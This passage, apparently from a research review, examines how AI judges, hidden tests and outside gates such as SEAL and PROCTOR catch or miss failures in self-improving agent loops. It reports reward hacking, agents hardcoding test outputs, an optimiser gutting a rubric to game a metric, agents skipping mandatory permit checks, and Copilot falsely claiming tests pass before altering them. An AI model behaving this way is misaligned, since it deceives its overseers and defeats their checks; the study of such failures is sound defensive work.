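Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

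effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many judges one adds with the same average correlation, the total can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

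Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors correlated only slightly more within a model family than between families, and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude and Gemini. This weakens the case for using mixed panels to reduce shared mistakes, though they may still help against self-preference. Step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike.

Many of these items are ambiguous, so the majority label is not always clearly correct, and the judges may sometimes have had good reason to disagree with it. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The figure may not carry over to code review or long answers, which Kohli did not test. The comparison with the best judge is also slightly unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires correct labels. Without them, a panel at least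 avoids relying on the worst judge alone.

A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), points the same way. It tested 15 models, and the best one was right on 90.5% of questions. A majority vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong answer.

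Kohli tested established methods for combining the verdicts, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they could use correct labels to set the weights. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a method that needs no labels and accounts for dependence between verifiers, which simple voting ignores.

There is a limit to what such methods can learn, though. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each judge's score as the sum of three parts: the true quality q, an error c that all judges share, and an error u of the judge's own. If the parts are independent, the error in the average of J judges has variance

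Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Adding judges reduces the effect of their individual errors but not the error they share. Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the shared error either, because it depends only on the individual errors. If every judge gives a padded answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all the judges may overrate padding by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can distinguish these cases without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

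Searching through more candidates makes the shared error more harmful, since the search may find the candidates that all the judges overrate. For errors with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab show that the panel overrates the winner of K candidates by at most

b + √(2v ln K)

on average, where b is a constant offset and v measures the spread of the error in the panel's average. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the second term by about 1.7. This is an upper limit and the actual harm may be smaller, but adding judges can't bring v down to zero while they share an error.

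Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school mathematics using a panel of evaluators instead of correct answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would say "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly the same as with correct answers, so a loop can improve a lot through self-evaluation. But when training went on much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator accepted them.

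Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself and three others. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found phrases that worked on most of the evaluators. Showing the evaluator the correct answer in 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse, and with 10%, accuracy stayed stable. In this experiment, a little ground truth helped more than three extra evaluators. The experiment used one small model on problems with a single numerical answer, so the 1% figure may not carry over to other work.

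### Visible tests, hidden tests and a judge

*SpecBench* and *EvilGenie*, two benchmarks for coding agents, seem to support different conclusions about which additional check is worth having. Hidden tests revealed large failures in *SpecBench* but added little in *EvilGenie*.

SpecBench has 30 tasks, which range from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could run visible tests, each of which covered a single feature. The researchers kept back other tests that used the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the two pass rates:

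gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Agents running models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all the visible tests, so those tests could hardly distinguish good programs from bad ones, though the hidden tests still could. The gap between visible and hidden test results grew with program size. In the worst tenth of runs, it was at least about 27 percentage points larger for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

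In one search, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another candidate was a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because its visible score was higher.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking". That seems too strong, since an honest agent unable to combine the features would produce the same gap. The distinction matters less for an acceptance decision, because the program is broken either way.

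Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair the loop by giving the agent more visible tests. These tests combined features, and in one version they were about as difficult as the hidden ones. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the feedback, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right.

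Even a large test suite can leave out a whole kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. In nearly all the failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that called a two-parameter function with three arguments. The established suite contained only valid programs, so adding more valid programs would not have exposed the problem.

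*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a setting where they could easily cheat, for example by opening the file with the expected answers and copying them into their programs. The researchers looked for cheating with hidden tests and with judge models that read the problem and the final code, and people reviewed the suspicious cases. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 made no errors.

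The hidden tests added little to this. They wrongly flagged programs that used no shortcut but were too slow or mishandled an unusual input. They also missed three programs by Claude Sonnet 4 that relied on a shortcut and happened to pass every test.

The two results are compatible. EvilGenie's hidden tests were a random sample of up to 30% of each problem's original tests, so they resembled the visible ones and shared their gaps. SpecBench's hidden tests checked something the visible tests did not. EvilGenie's judge also had a different kind of evidence, because it could read the code and see a table of copied answers. In terms of the bound, SpecBench's hidden tests and EvilGenie's judge raised TV considerably, while EvilGenie's hidden tests raised it only slightly.

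The two benchmarks also measure different things. A program can still fail when a judge finds no cheating, and most of the failures in SpecBench were not cheating.

EvilGenie's result is based on only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and people did not check every unflagged program, so the judges may have missed some cases. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in larger programs than in contest solutions, noting that judges in ImpossibleBench did substantially worse on fixes to real software than on contest problems. A judge that reads the code is therefore a much less certain substitute for hidden tests when programs are as large as those in SpecBench.

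### When more metrics are enough

Letting the system see the metrics does little harm if passing them is practically the same as doing the job. For example, when a program checks formal proofs and the system can't change the theorem or the checker, an invalid proof will almost never pass, however many attempts the system makes. Few tasks can be checked this completely, but some parts of a task may be, such as whether a file has the right format.

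More metrics may also be enough when the likely failures are few and well known, each has its own metric, and the system gets only a few attempts. Using several verifiers to choose among finished answers comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, and the experiments that favour more verifiers found their gains in this setting. A long search through a large program is much further from meeting them.

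A developer can test whether a new metric adds anything by collecting candidates of known quality and looking at the bad ones that pass all the existing metrics. If nearly all of these pass the new metric too, it adds little. If it rejects many of them and few of the good candidates, it is worth having. The candidates should come from late in the loop, after the system has had time to adapt to the existing metrics, because earlier ones would make the metrics look better than they are. Somebody also has to establish the candidates' quality by running the software in real use, checking it against known answers or having an expert examine it. The loop's own scores can't establish it, for the reason Afrin and Shihab give.

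## What happened in experiments when an outside test decided?

In two studies from July 2026, an outside test decided which changes a self-improvement loop kept. Both found better final results than when the agent decided for itself. But part of the improvement came from restoring the previous version after a change was rejected, which a loop can also do using its own tests. Both studies are also small.

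### Game-playing programs and a hidden audit

In Guo and colleagues' Atari experiments, the models started with a weak program and a first set of tests, and rewrote both over ten rounds. The researchers then measured the final program's true score, which was its average over 30 complete games the agent never saw. The controls in these games behaved a little differently from usual, for example by sometimes repeating an action.

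Their protective software is called the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). In each round, it works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests. If the candidate fails some basic validity checks, the software rejects it at once.
2. The agent's tests score the new program. The software logs this self-score but does not use it in the decision.
3. The software runs the incumbent and the candidate on hidden audit games and averages their scores, which give b for the incumbent and c for the candidate.
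4. It works out the slack, the loss it will tolerate: δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|). Here δ_min is a fixed minimum and ρ a fixed fraction of the incumbent's score.
5. If c ≥ b − δ, the candidate becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the software restores the old program and the old tests.
6. The agent learns whether the software accepted the candidate, and nothing else about the audit.

The slack keeps the software from rejecting a candidate over a small chance difference. But a candidate can also pass without improving on the incumbent, and small losses can add up because the software compares each candidate only with the latest incumbent. If the slack were 10%, for example, the audit score could fall by a total of 65% over ten accepted candidates.

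The audit and the true score use different games, so a program can pass the audit and still do badly in the final evaluation. The experiment could therefore have shown that the gate was useless.

Without SEAL, seven models each worked on five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 scored below random play in the games themselves. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that lost every point and scored −21, barely below the random-play average of −20.7. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on its own tests for all five games, including Pong, where its program lost every point, and Seaquest, where its program scored nothing.

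Some of this gap comes from the altered controls, which the agent could not have known about. In addition, the self-score of 0.90 is a pass rate, so it did not predict a particular number of points. But the score would have badly misled anyone who used it to decide which program to keep.

Some agents never found a program that worked. Others found one and later overwrote it, while their tests changed to suit the new version. An outside test that decides which version to keep can prevent the second failure but does little about the first, because it can only select from the programs the agent writes.

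Guo and colleagues also tried stricter rules for the agent's own tests. One allowed the agent to strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and another required each new program to beat a trivial one. They tried both on the brick-breaking game Breakout, with six models and three runs per model. Each rule lowered the average true score for four of the six models. An agent can make its tests harder and still test the wrong situations, and a program that beats a trivial one may be much worse than the program it replaces.

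The table gives the average true scores on Breakout for the other conditions. A human reference score is 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Own tests decide, with rollback | SEAL | SEAL, audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
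| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Every model did better with SEAL than with no protection. The result for Gemini-3-Flash is the most convincing, because its runs were close enough together that the worst run with SEAL must have beaten the best run without it. Doubao's average of 35.1 is much weaker evidence, since its best and worst runs were 52 points apart.

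In the last column, the software told the agent the audit scores after a rejection. The average fell for five of the six models and rose for none, perhaps because the agent began to aim for the audit score. Doubao's average fell the most, but its runs varied so much that the drop could easily be chance. Even with the scores revealed, the gate did better than no protection for five of the six models. Keeping the scores secret therefore seems to have helped, but most of the gate's benefit remained without secrecy.

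SEAL was also tested on three other games with four models. It raised the true score in nine of the 12 comparisons, made no difference in two and lowered it slightly in one. The two ties were Pong programs that lost every point with or without SEAL. GPT-5.5's score rose from 272 to 640 on Space Invaders, but only from 779 to 801 on Ms. Pac-Man, which is well within the variation between runs.

### How much of the gain came from rollback?

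Adding SEAL to an unprotected loop introduces both an outside test to judge the candidate and a way to undo a bad change. Letting the agent's own tests decide, with rollback, introduces only the way to undo a bad change.

In the main Breakout experiment, the number of candidates could differ between conditions, so some of the gain might have come from more searching. Guo and colleagues therefore ran another comparison with the same number of candidates in each condition. The results are averages over four models.

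| | No protection | Own tests decide, with rollback | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best true score during the run | 14.6 | 14.4 | 15.8 |
| Final true score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Candidates rejected per run | 0 | 4 | 6.8 |

The agents found about equally good programs in all three conditions, but the unprotected loop then lost nearly half of its gains. Letting the agent's own tests decide whether to roll back achieved 6.2 of the 7.7 points that SEAL added, or about 80%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this method did slightly better than SEAL, with 16.4 against 16.2.

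In the main experiment, by contrast, rollback on the agent's own tests accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. The same four models averaged 7.5 with no protection, 10.1 with the agent's own tests and 18.3 with SEAL. GPT-5.5 with the agent's own tests averaged 7.2 over three runs in the main experiment but reached 19.9 in the matched one. The matched comparison is fairer, but it appears to have only one run for each model and condition. Rollback alone probably explains a good deal of SEAL's advantage, but it is hard to say how much of that advantage needs an outside test.

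Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, studied the two parts separately. Their loop revised the instructions of an agent that handled simulated airline customers. To test how much verdict quality matters, they flipped a growing share of correct verdicts at random and had the loop choose among eight candidates. When the verdicts were pure noise, the chosen candidate solved 6.7 percentage points fewer tasks than with perfect verdicts. The trend was not statistically significant with 20 test tasks, and it could not have been very large, because the best candidate was only 6.9 points better than the average one. Accurate verdicts matter more when candidates differ more, as they do when one edit can ruin a working game program.

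Wang and Qi also found that rollback depends on having kept the old version. Restoring a stored copy of the instructions returned the agent's behaviour to normal, within the usual variation between runs. When the system had to write a new edit to undo the change, 16% fewer tasks had the same outcome as before, after allowing for that variation. Timing also matters. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), agents built up a collection of reusable skills, and removing the harmful ones later did not undo all of the damage. SEAL avoids this problem by restoring the incumbent before the next round begins.

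Even with prompt rollback, a gate can keep the wrong program. In an example run on Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash without protection reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its own tests passed nearly every time. In a longer run with SEAL, the software accepted two early candidates and rejected the next 19. The second accepted candidate raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8.

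The audit, a proxy based on a limited number of games, ranked the two programs in the wrong order even though the agent could neither control nor see it. The 19 later candidates scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit, so SEAL was probably right to reject them, but the loop never regained the 3.8 points it had lost and finished only 1.6 points above the unprotected run.

### Sign-up pages and simulated visitors

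In the sign-up experiment of Park and Choi, no test of the pages themselves can settle whether an edit will bring more sign-ups.

Park and Choi observed a self-judging loop fail in practice. An agent ran a consumer web service for six weeks, in 61 cycles, and judged its own progress, counting new analysis as progress. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. Once cycles had to pass an outside check for real-world results, the agent turned from analysis to releasing features in the next cycles. But this evidence comes from only one service, and the intervention changed both who judged the work and what counted as progress.

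In the experiment, a simulator sent a fixed group of visitors to each version of the pages. The chance that a visitor signed up depended on whether there was a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps the process had and how long the text was. The agent did not know this formula. Because the visitors and the random numbers stayed the same within a run, the number of sign-ups changed only when the pages did. Before each run, the researchers checked that the simulator was isolated by confirming that the agent could not retrieve a secret string stored in it.

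The experiment had three arms, each with three runs of six edits. In the first, the agent decided whether to keep each edit. In the second, a judge model stronger than the agent decided. It could read the complete pages, the changes, the agent's summary and its own earlier verdicts, but not the sign-up count. It was told to reject an edit unless there was evidence for it, and warned that plausible decorations could put visitors off. In the third, the loop kept an edit only if the sign-up count rose. After a rejection, the software restored the last accepted pages.

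The agent described its edit as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. Each arm happened to have 10 of these unproductive edits and 8 real improvements, which makes the arms easy to compare. Every arm started from about 33 sign-ups.

| Who decided | Unproductive edits accepted | Real improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups (average) | Final sign-ups (average) |
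|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The stronger judge | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulated sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

One run in the first arm shows how the loop typically lost sign-ups. The first three edits removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added praise from users, an email box and a testimonial. Each addition is standard advice for such pages, but each lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91. The loop's own log recorded all six edits as improvements.

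The judge was stricter, but 4 of the 9 edits it accepted were unproductive. It approved a decorated page header with a list of benefits as helpful to visitors, and sign-ups fell by 23. It also rejected 3 of the 8 improvements, so an even stricter judge would have rejected more of them. It accepted 63% of the improvements and 40% of the unproductive edits, but with only 18 edits that difference could be chance.

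Park and Choi also describe an early version of the setup in which rejected edits stayed on the live pages. The final number of sign-ups in that version did not clearly differ between the three arms. The verdicts were recorded but did not change the pages, and the better evaluator made no clear difference until the software started to act on its rejections.

### A task on which the judge made no errors

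The judge may not have been good enough. To test this, Park and Choi gave the same evaluators a second task, in which success meant meeting five stated requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. Anyone who read the pages could tell whether they met these requirements. On this task, the judge accepted every edit that helped and no others.

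The agent judged its own edits no better than before. It approved all of them, and half achieved nothing, even though it could have checked them against the requirements. In an earlier version of the experiment, 17% of the edits the judge accepted on this task also achieved nothing, but the software had been cutting off part of the judge's input. These errors disappeared once the judge could read the full pages and see what had changed.

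Park and Choi conclude that the judge's problem on the first task was missing information. That seems right and agrees with the results of Gabor and colleagues, whose judges could spot cheating because the evidence was in the code they read. But the two tasks also differ in other ways. Checking five stated requirements is much easier than predicting how visitors will react, and the unproductive edits did damage in the first task but only added nothing in the second. A judge that knew the simulator's formula might have done well on the first task too, but the experiment did not include one.

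### Does the agent need to know the score?

In the third arm, the agent learned how many sign-ups each edit had gained or lost. It could have used these numbers to write better edits, so some of the improvement may have come from the feedback rather than the gate. Park and Choi therefore ran three more trials in which the agent learned only whether the loop had kept its edit. The pages ended with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers. Individual runs ranged from 104 to 122 without the numbers and from 92 to 130 with them, and the share of unproductive edits was similar.

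SEAL's audit scores did not help the agents either, so in both studies most of the benefit seems to have come from the decision itself. Six edits may be too few for an agent to learn much from the numbers, or to learn how to exploit them. A longer run could give different results, and how much a gate should reveal depends partly on how often the loop consults it.

### The email check

At one point, the agent removed the email confirmation step for new users. Sign-ups rose by 7, so by the outside measure this was an improvement. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified sign-ups.

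Park and Choi count this rejection as one of the judge's mistakes, but many companies would agree with the judge. Without this edit, the judge rejected two of seven real improvements instead of three of eight. An outside gate that counts only sign-ups would have accepted the edit, along with any other that raised sign-ups while worsening something the gate doesn't measure. Park and Choi suggest using several signals, or a measure that accounts for the quality of sign-ups.

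### Limits of the two experiments

The outside gate in the sign-up experiment could not make errors, because the same count decided whether to keep an edit and whether the edit was an improvement. For the same reason, the final number of sign-ups in that arm always equals the highest number reached. The informative results are the error rates of the other two evaluators and the number of sign-ups each arm reached. Park and Choi say this too, and they don't claim that the ranking of the arms would hold up in a larger study. One run with the outside gate ended at 92, about the same as the run described above in which the agent approved everything.

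SEAL faced a harder test because its audit and the final evaluation used different games, and it made mistakes. The sign-up experiment shows more clearly why a judge fails, because Park and Choi kept the agent and the task the same and varied what the evaluator could see.

The sizes of the errors in the sign-up experiment also depend on the simulator's formula. If praise from other users had attracted visitors, the agent and the judge would both have looked better. Park and Choi defend the design by pointing to large experiments on real websites where, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible did not help. However, their simulator gives an immediate, exact answer. Counts of real visitors would vary by chance, so a gate that kept every edit followed by a rise would sometimes keep bad edits and throw out good ones.

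They also changed their definition of false progress. Their draft plan counted an accepted edit as false progress only if it left the number of sign-ups the same. All three arms had a rate of zero by that definition, because every unproductive edit that the agent or the judge accepted had reduced sign-ups. They sensibly expanded the definition to include losses and reported both results. But they had not formally frozen their plan before the experiment, so it is best to treat the study as exploratory.

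Both studies used three runs for most of their results, and results from so few runs may not recur. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), models rewrote their own instructions, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of test questions. In a first round with three runs, the loop seemed to make the model worse at sorting customers' banking questions. That loss did not recur in a preregistered study with eight new runs.

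### Robots, cars and other later tests

The closest thing to a replication of the Atari study is *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which cites that study and reports similar comparisons with simulated robot arms and self-driving cars. In each round, a loop retrained the software that controls the robot or car. Either the loop's own judge or a sealed outside judge then decided whether to keep the new version.

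In the driving experiment, the cars trained on data from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the outside judge scored them in Boston. When the loop relied on a critic that learned from its own judgments, it kept one new version in each of three runs, and all three drove worse in Boston than the versions they replaced. The outside judge correctly rejected all 15 candidates in its runs, but those runs made no progress.

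A more accurate judge would not have solved this. In a separate set of runs, perfectly accurate scores on the loop's own data would have led it to keep 8 of 15 candidates because they had really improved on that data, even though they did worse in Boston. Recording hidden scores without using them to decide would not have solved it either. In the runs where the loop's critic decided, the researchers also recorded the Boston scores, and the loop still kept the worse versions.

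Huang and colleagues also tested whether their gate could recognise improvements, because a gate that rejects everything is safe but useless. They gave it 76 pairs of driving programs whose difference in performance in Boston they already knew. It accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of the 59 changes for the worse. In a loop designed to produce real gains, the driving score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when the outside judge decided which changes to accept, and to 0.649 when the loop's own critic decided. The critic was too pessimistic and accepted only one of 11 first steps, all of which were improvements.

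However, letting an outside test decide did not always work better. In that same loop, accurate scores on the loop's own data led to 0.689, because this time the gains carried over and the outside test left many of the smaller ones undecided. With the robot arms, success rates rose by 18 percentage points when the outside judge decided and by 21 when the loop's own classifier did. The classifier made several wrong decisions, but its final result was not clearly worse. Letting an outside test decide therefore seems most useful when the loop's own evidence is misleading, which is hard to know without some outside evidence.

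Two smaller results also favour outside evidence. In *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software collected lessons from its own work, and a test on 20 held-out tasks determined whether each round of lessons was kept. The test accepted two rounds and rejected the third, and the success rate on 40 other tasks rose from 66% to 80%. When the system relied on the agent's own reports of success instead of checking them against the truth, it stored at least one false lesson as verified in 12 of 24 tasks. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a gate that tries to disprove each lesson before the agent can store it. Replacing this gate with a judge model lowered results by about 3 to 5 points on two sets of agent tasks.

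Other results suggest that a gate can be unnecessary or harmful. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent that updates its own store of experience. A gate flagged two of three updates as harmful, with measured losses of 10.4 and 6.2 points. When the system ran without the gate and kept all three updates, every version scored 14.5 to 18 points higher than the original on a separate set of tasks, so the apparent losses were noise. The experiment covered only a few rounds, and a harmful update might have appeared later.

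Noise can also make a gate accept changes it should reject. In Hu and Tang's loops, the model did not write the test questions or the scoring, but the loop reused the same questions. With 16 questions, the final test score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 fresh questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The loop had partly selected rewrites that happened to score well on those particular questions. Something similar may have happened when SEAL accepted the program with the better audit score and the worse true score.

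Hu and Tang tested several rules that required stronger evidence before accepting a candidate. One rule chose the best candidate on half of the questions and then required it to beat the incumbent on the other half. Over whole runs, none of the stricter rules reliably did better than keeping whatever scored higher, and some gave up real gains. *SAGE* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that edit a document of working instructions. A gate that accounted for noise accepted far fewer harmful edits than the usual rule and ended with the highest score in all 20 settings. The results may differ because most rewrites after the first in Hu and Tang's loops were harmful or made little difference, so there were few real gains for even a better rule to keep.

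## What makes an outside check binding?

A check is binding if its rejection reliably stops the candidate, whatever the system reports about its own work. In the experiments with outside tests, the researchers' software enforced each verdict, so a rejected candidate usually could not proceed. Candidates can get past checks more easily in working systems, where an agent may skip the check, a crashed test may count as a pass, or a developer in a hurry may accept a rejected change.

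*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the fullest account of an attempt to build such a check. It is a field report on loops that rewrote the prompts (written instructions) for AI agents that reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code.

### A loop with separated roles

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four components. The Critic reads the cases that the current prompt gets wrong and explains why, but may not propose new text. The Optimizer drafts a patch, a small set of edits to the prompt, but cannot run tests or apply its own edits. The Teacher, a judge model, grades the text of the patch but cannot change it. Only the Orchestrator can run evaluations, write files or apply a patch.

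Before the Teacher receives a patch, ordinary code runs four checks on it. The code limits the number of edits and of added examples, looks for instructions to the agent to read files or run commands, and confirms that the patched prompt still parses and specifies the same output format.

Let S be the current prompt and p the patch. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the measured pass rate on a set of training cases. The acceptance rule is

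apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

keep p only if R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

A mechanical rejection stands even if the Teacher would have approved the patch. The pass rate then measures how well the patched prompt performs, which nobody can tell from reading it. If the patch fails at any of these stages, the Optimizer may revise it up to three times. If it still fails, the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

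Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds on ten sets of cases. Six were patches that a loop relying on the Teacher would have kept. They had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Wahi argues that no single faulty component can complete a bad change. That seems right for the Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher, but the Orchestrator both applies patches and measures the results. The rule also has a gap, because R comes from cases that the Critic can read, and the score on held-out cases only triggers a warning and can't block a patch. On some case sets, a judge model also helps decide what passes. One optimiser learned to open every explanation with vocabulary that the judge favoured, which raised the reasoning pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% while the agent got no better at finding violations.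 A patch like that easily meets the requirement on R.

The sets ranged from 9 to 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. All the models came from one family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Wahi leaves the comparison with an ordinary loop to a companion paper, so the 13 interventions show that the checks changed decisions, but not that those changes improved the final prompts.

### The check runs every time, and before the change takes effect

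An agent that has to call a check itself may skip it. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes three weeks of trying to slow down the coding agents that worked on an app for live-music fans. Every change needed a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to proof that it worked. The permit was mandatory under the agents' instructions, but agents still submitted changes without one.

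Meiklejohn then wrote a script to block uploads that had no permit. But somebody had to install the script in each copy of the code, a step that did not help with the agent's assigned task. By Meiklejohn's count, agents skipped, broke or went around the permit nine times. The check on the server avoided this weakness because it ran on every proposed change and failed those without a permit.

Some code changes are merged without any automated check. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that agents had written and developers had merged. No automated checks ran on 11.2% of the pull requests merged by a project's core developers and 19.1% of those merged by more peripheral developers. Some of these projects may have had no checks to run.

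The check also has to finish before the change takes effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a checkpoint after an irreversible deployment can only document the result. The agent has to wait for the verdict, because if it carries on, a rejection may arrive after later steps have come to depend on the change.

Wang and Qi measured the effects that remain when a change is rejected only after it has gone live. While a changed prompt was live, 17% of the simulated airline tasks ended differently, beyond the normal variation between runs. Outcomes improved on 18 tasks and worsened on 20, so the average barely moved. But restoring the old prompt would not reverse a refund the agent had already issued. PROCTOR applies a patch before measuring it, which does no harm as long as nobody is using the prompt in the meantime.

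### A missing or broken result blocks the candidate

An early prototype of Wahi's shows what can happen otherwise. A judge model rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability, and a second model, the optimiser, rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to experts' ratings. The loop kept the version of the instructions with the smallest mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's rating and the expert's.

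The optimiser replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge wrote prose with no ratings in it. The parser, the code that extracts ratings from the judge's answer, filled in a 3 for every quality instead of reporting a failure. The experts' ratings happened to be closer to a constant 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the error against the experts' ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the gate promoted the version with no rubric.

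This gate was binding because it ran on every candidate, its result decided what happened to each one, and no model could overturn that result by argument. It was still wrong, because the score no longer measured how well the candidate judged. A constant rating of 3 on a five-point scale is never off by more than 2, so a judge that has stopped working can score better on this metric than one that is merely erratic. Refusing to score an unreadable answer would have stopped the candidate. Measuring correlation with the experts' ratings would also have helped, since a constant rating earns no credit for correlation.

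PROCTOR's later check on the output format would probably have caught this patch, but in the prototype only a human audit caught it. Wahi's table of 13 automated interventions includes this incident, so the automated checks may have made only 12.

A check fails open if a fault in it lets candidates through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a check that was supposed to require a reproducible failure before an agent could change any code. When a program it needed was missing, the check stopped enforcing anything. In another system from the same work, the check blocks changes if the file containing its rules is missing, because an empty set of rules would accept every change.

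Blocking a candidate on every fault can reject good work, because the fault may have nothing to do with the candidate. In one of Wahi's loops, a patched prompt led the agent to give correct answers in a slightly different format. The scoring script crashed on the new format, which could give a good patch a score of zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends a third verdict, "indeterminate", for a check that crashed, ran out of time or tested the wrong version. The system then holds the candidate and repeats the check instead of discarding the work.

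Some faults produce no error message and a normal-looking score. Wang and Qi examined a judge model that scored the diversity of training data on their company's platform and was instructed to penalise data dominated by a few tasks. In the setting the platform used, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data, and gave the same score when the researchers removed every mention of imbalance. This happened in 9 of the 37 configurations tested. The researchers then replaced the general instruction with a numerical one, to score at most 0.10 if a single task supplied more than half of the examples. This worked in all 16 settings where it applied.

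### The check outranks the system's own verdict

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* describes a pull request in which a developer asked Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to convert a set of tests. The automated checks failed. Copilot made another change and replied that all tests were passing, but the checks still failed. After more attempts, it altered the tests to match what the software did, and the developer accepted the pull request with two checks still failing.

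Checks had failed on 16.5% of the agent-written pull requests that core developers merged, and on 20.0% of those that peripheral developers merged. These checks recorded a failure but did not block the merge. A failed check may concern only formatting, and a developer may have good reasons to merge anyway.

PROCTOR settles such conflicts by giving the mechanical checks priority over the Teacher. Wahi instead tried to improve the judge itself, using one that rated 54 codebases. Four rounds of stricter definitions, score caps and verification steps left exact agreement with the reference ratings at 43% to 46%, no better than at the start. Making the judge write its explanation before its score then raised agreement to 52%. Wahi concludes that constraining a judge works better than advising it.

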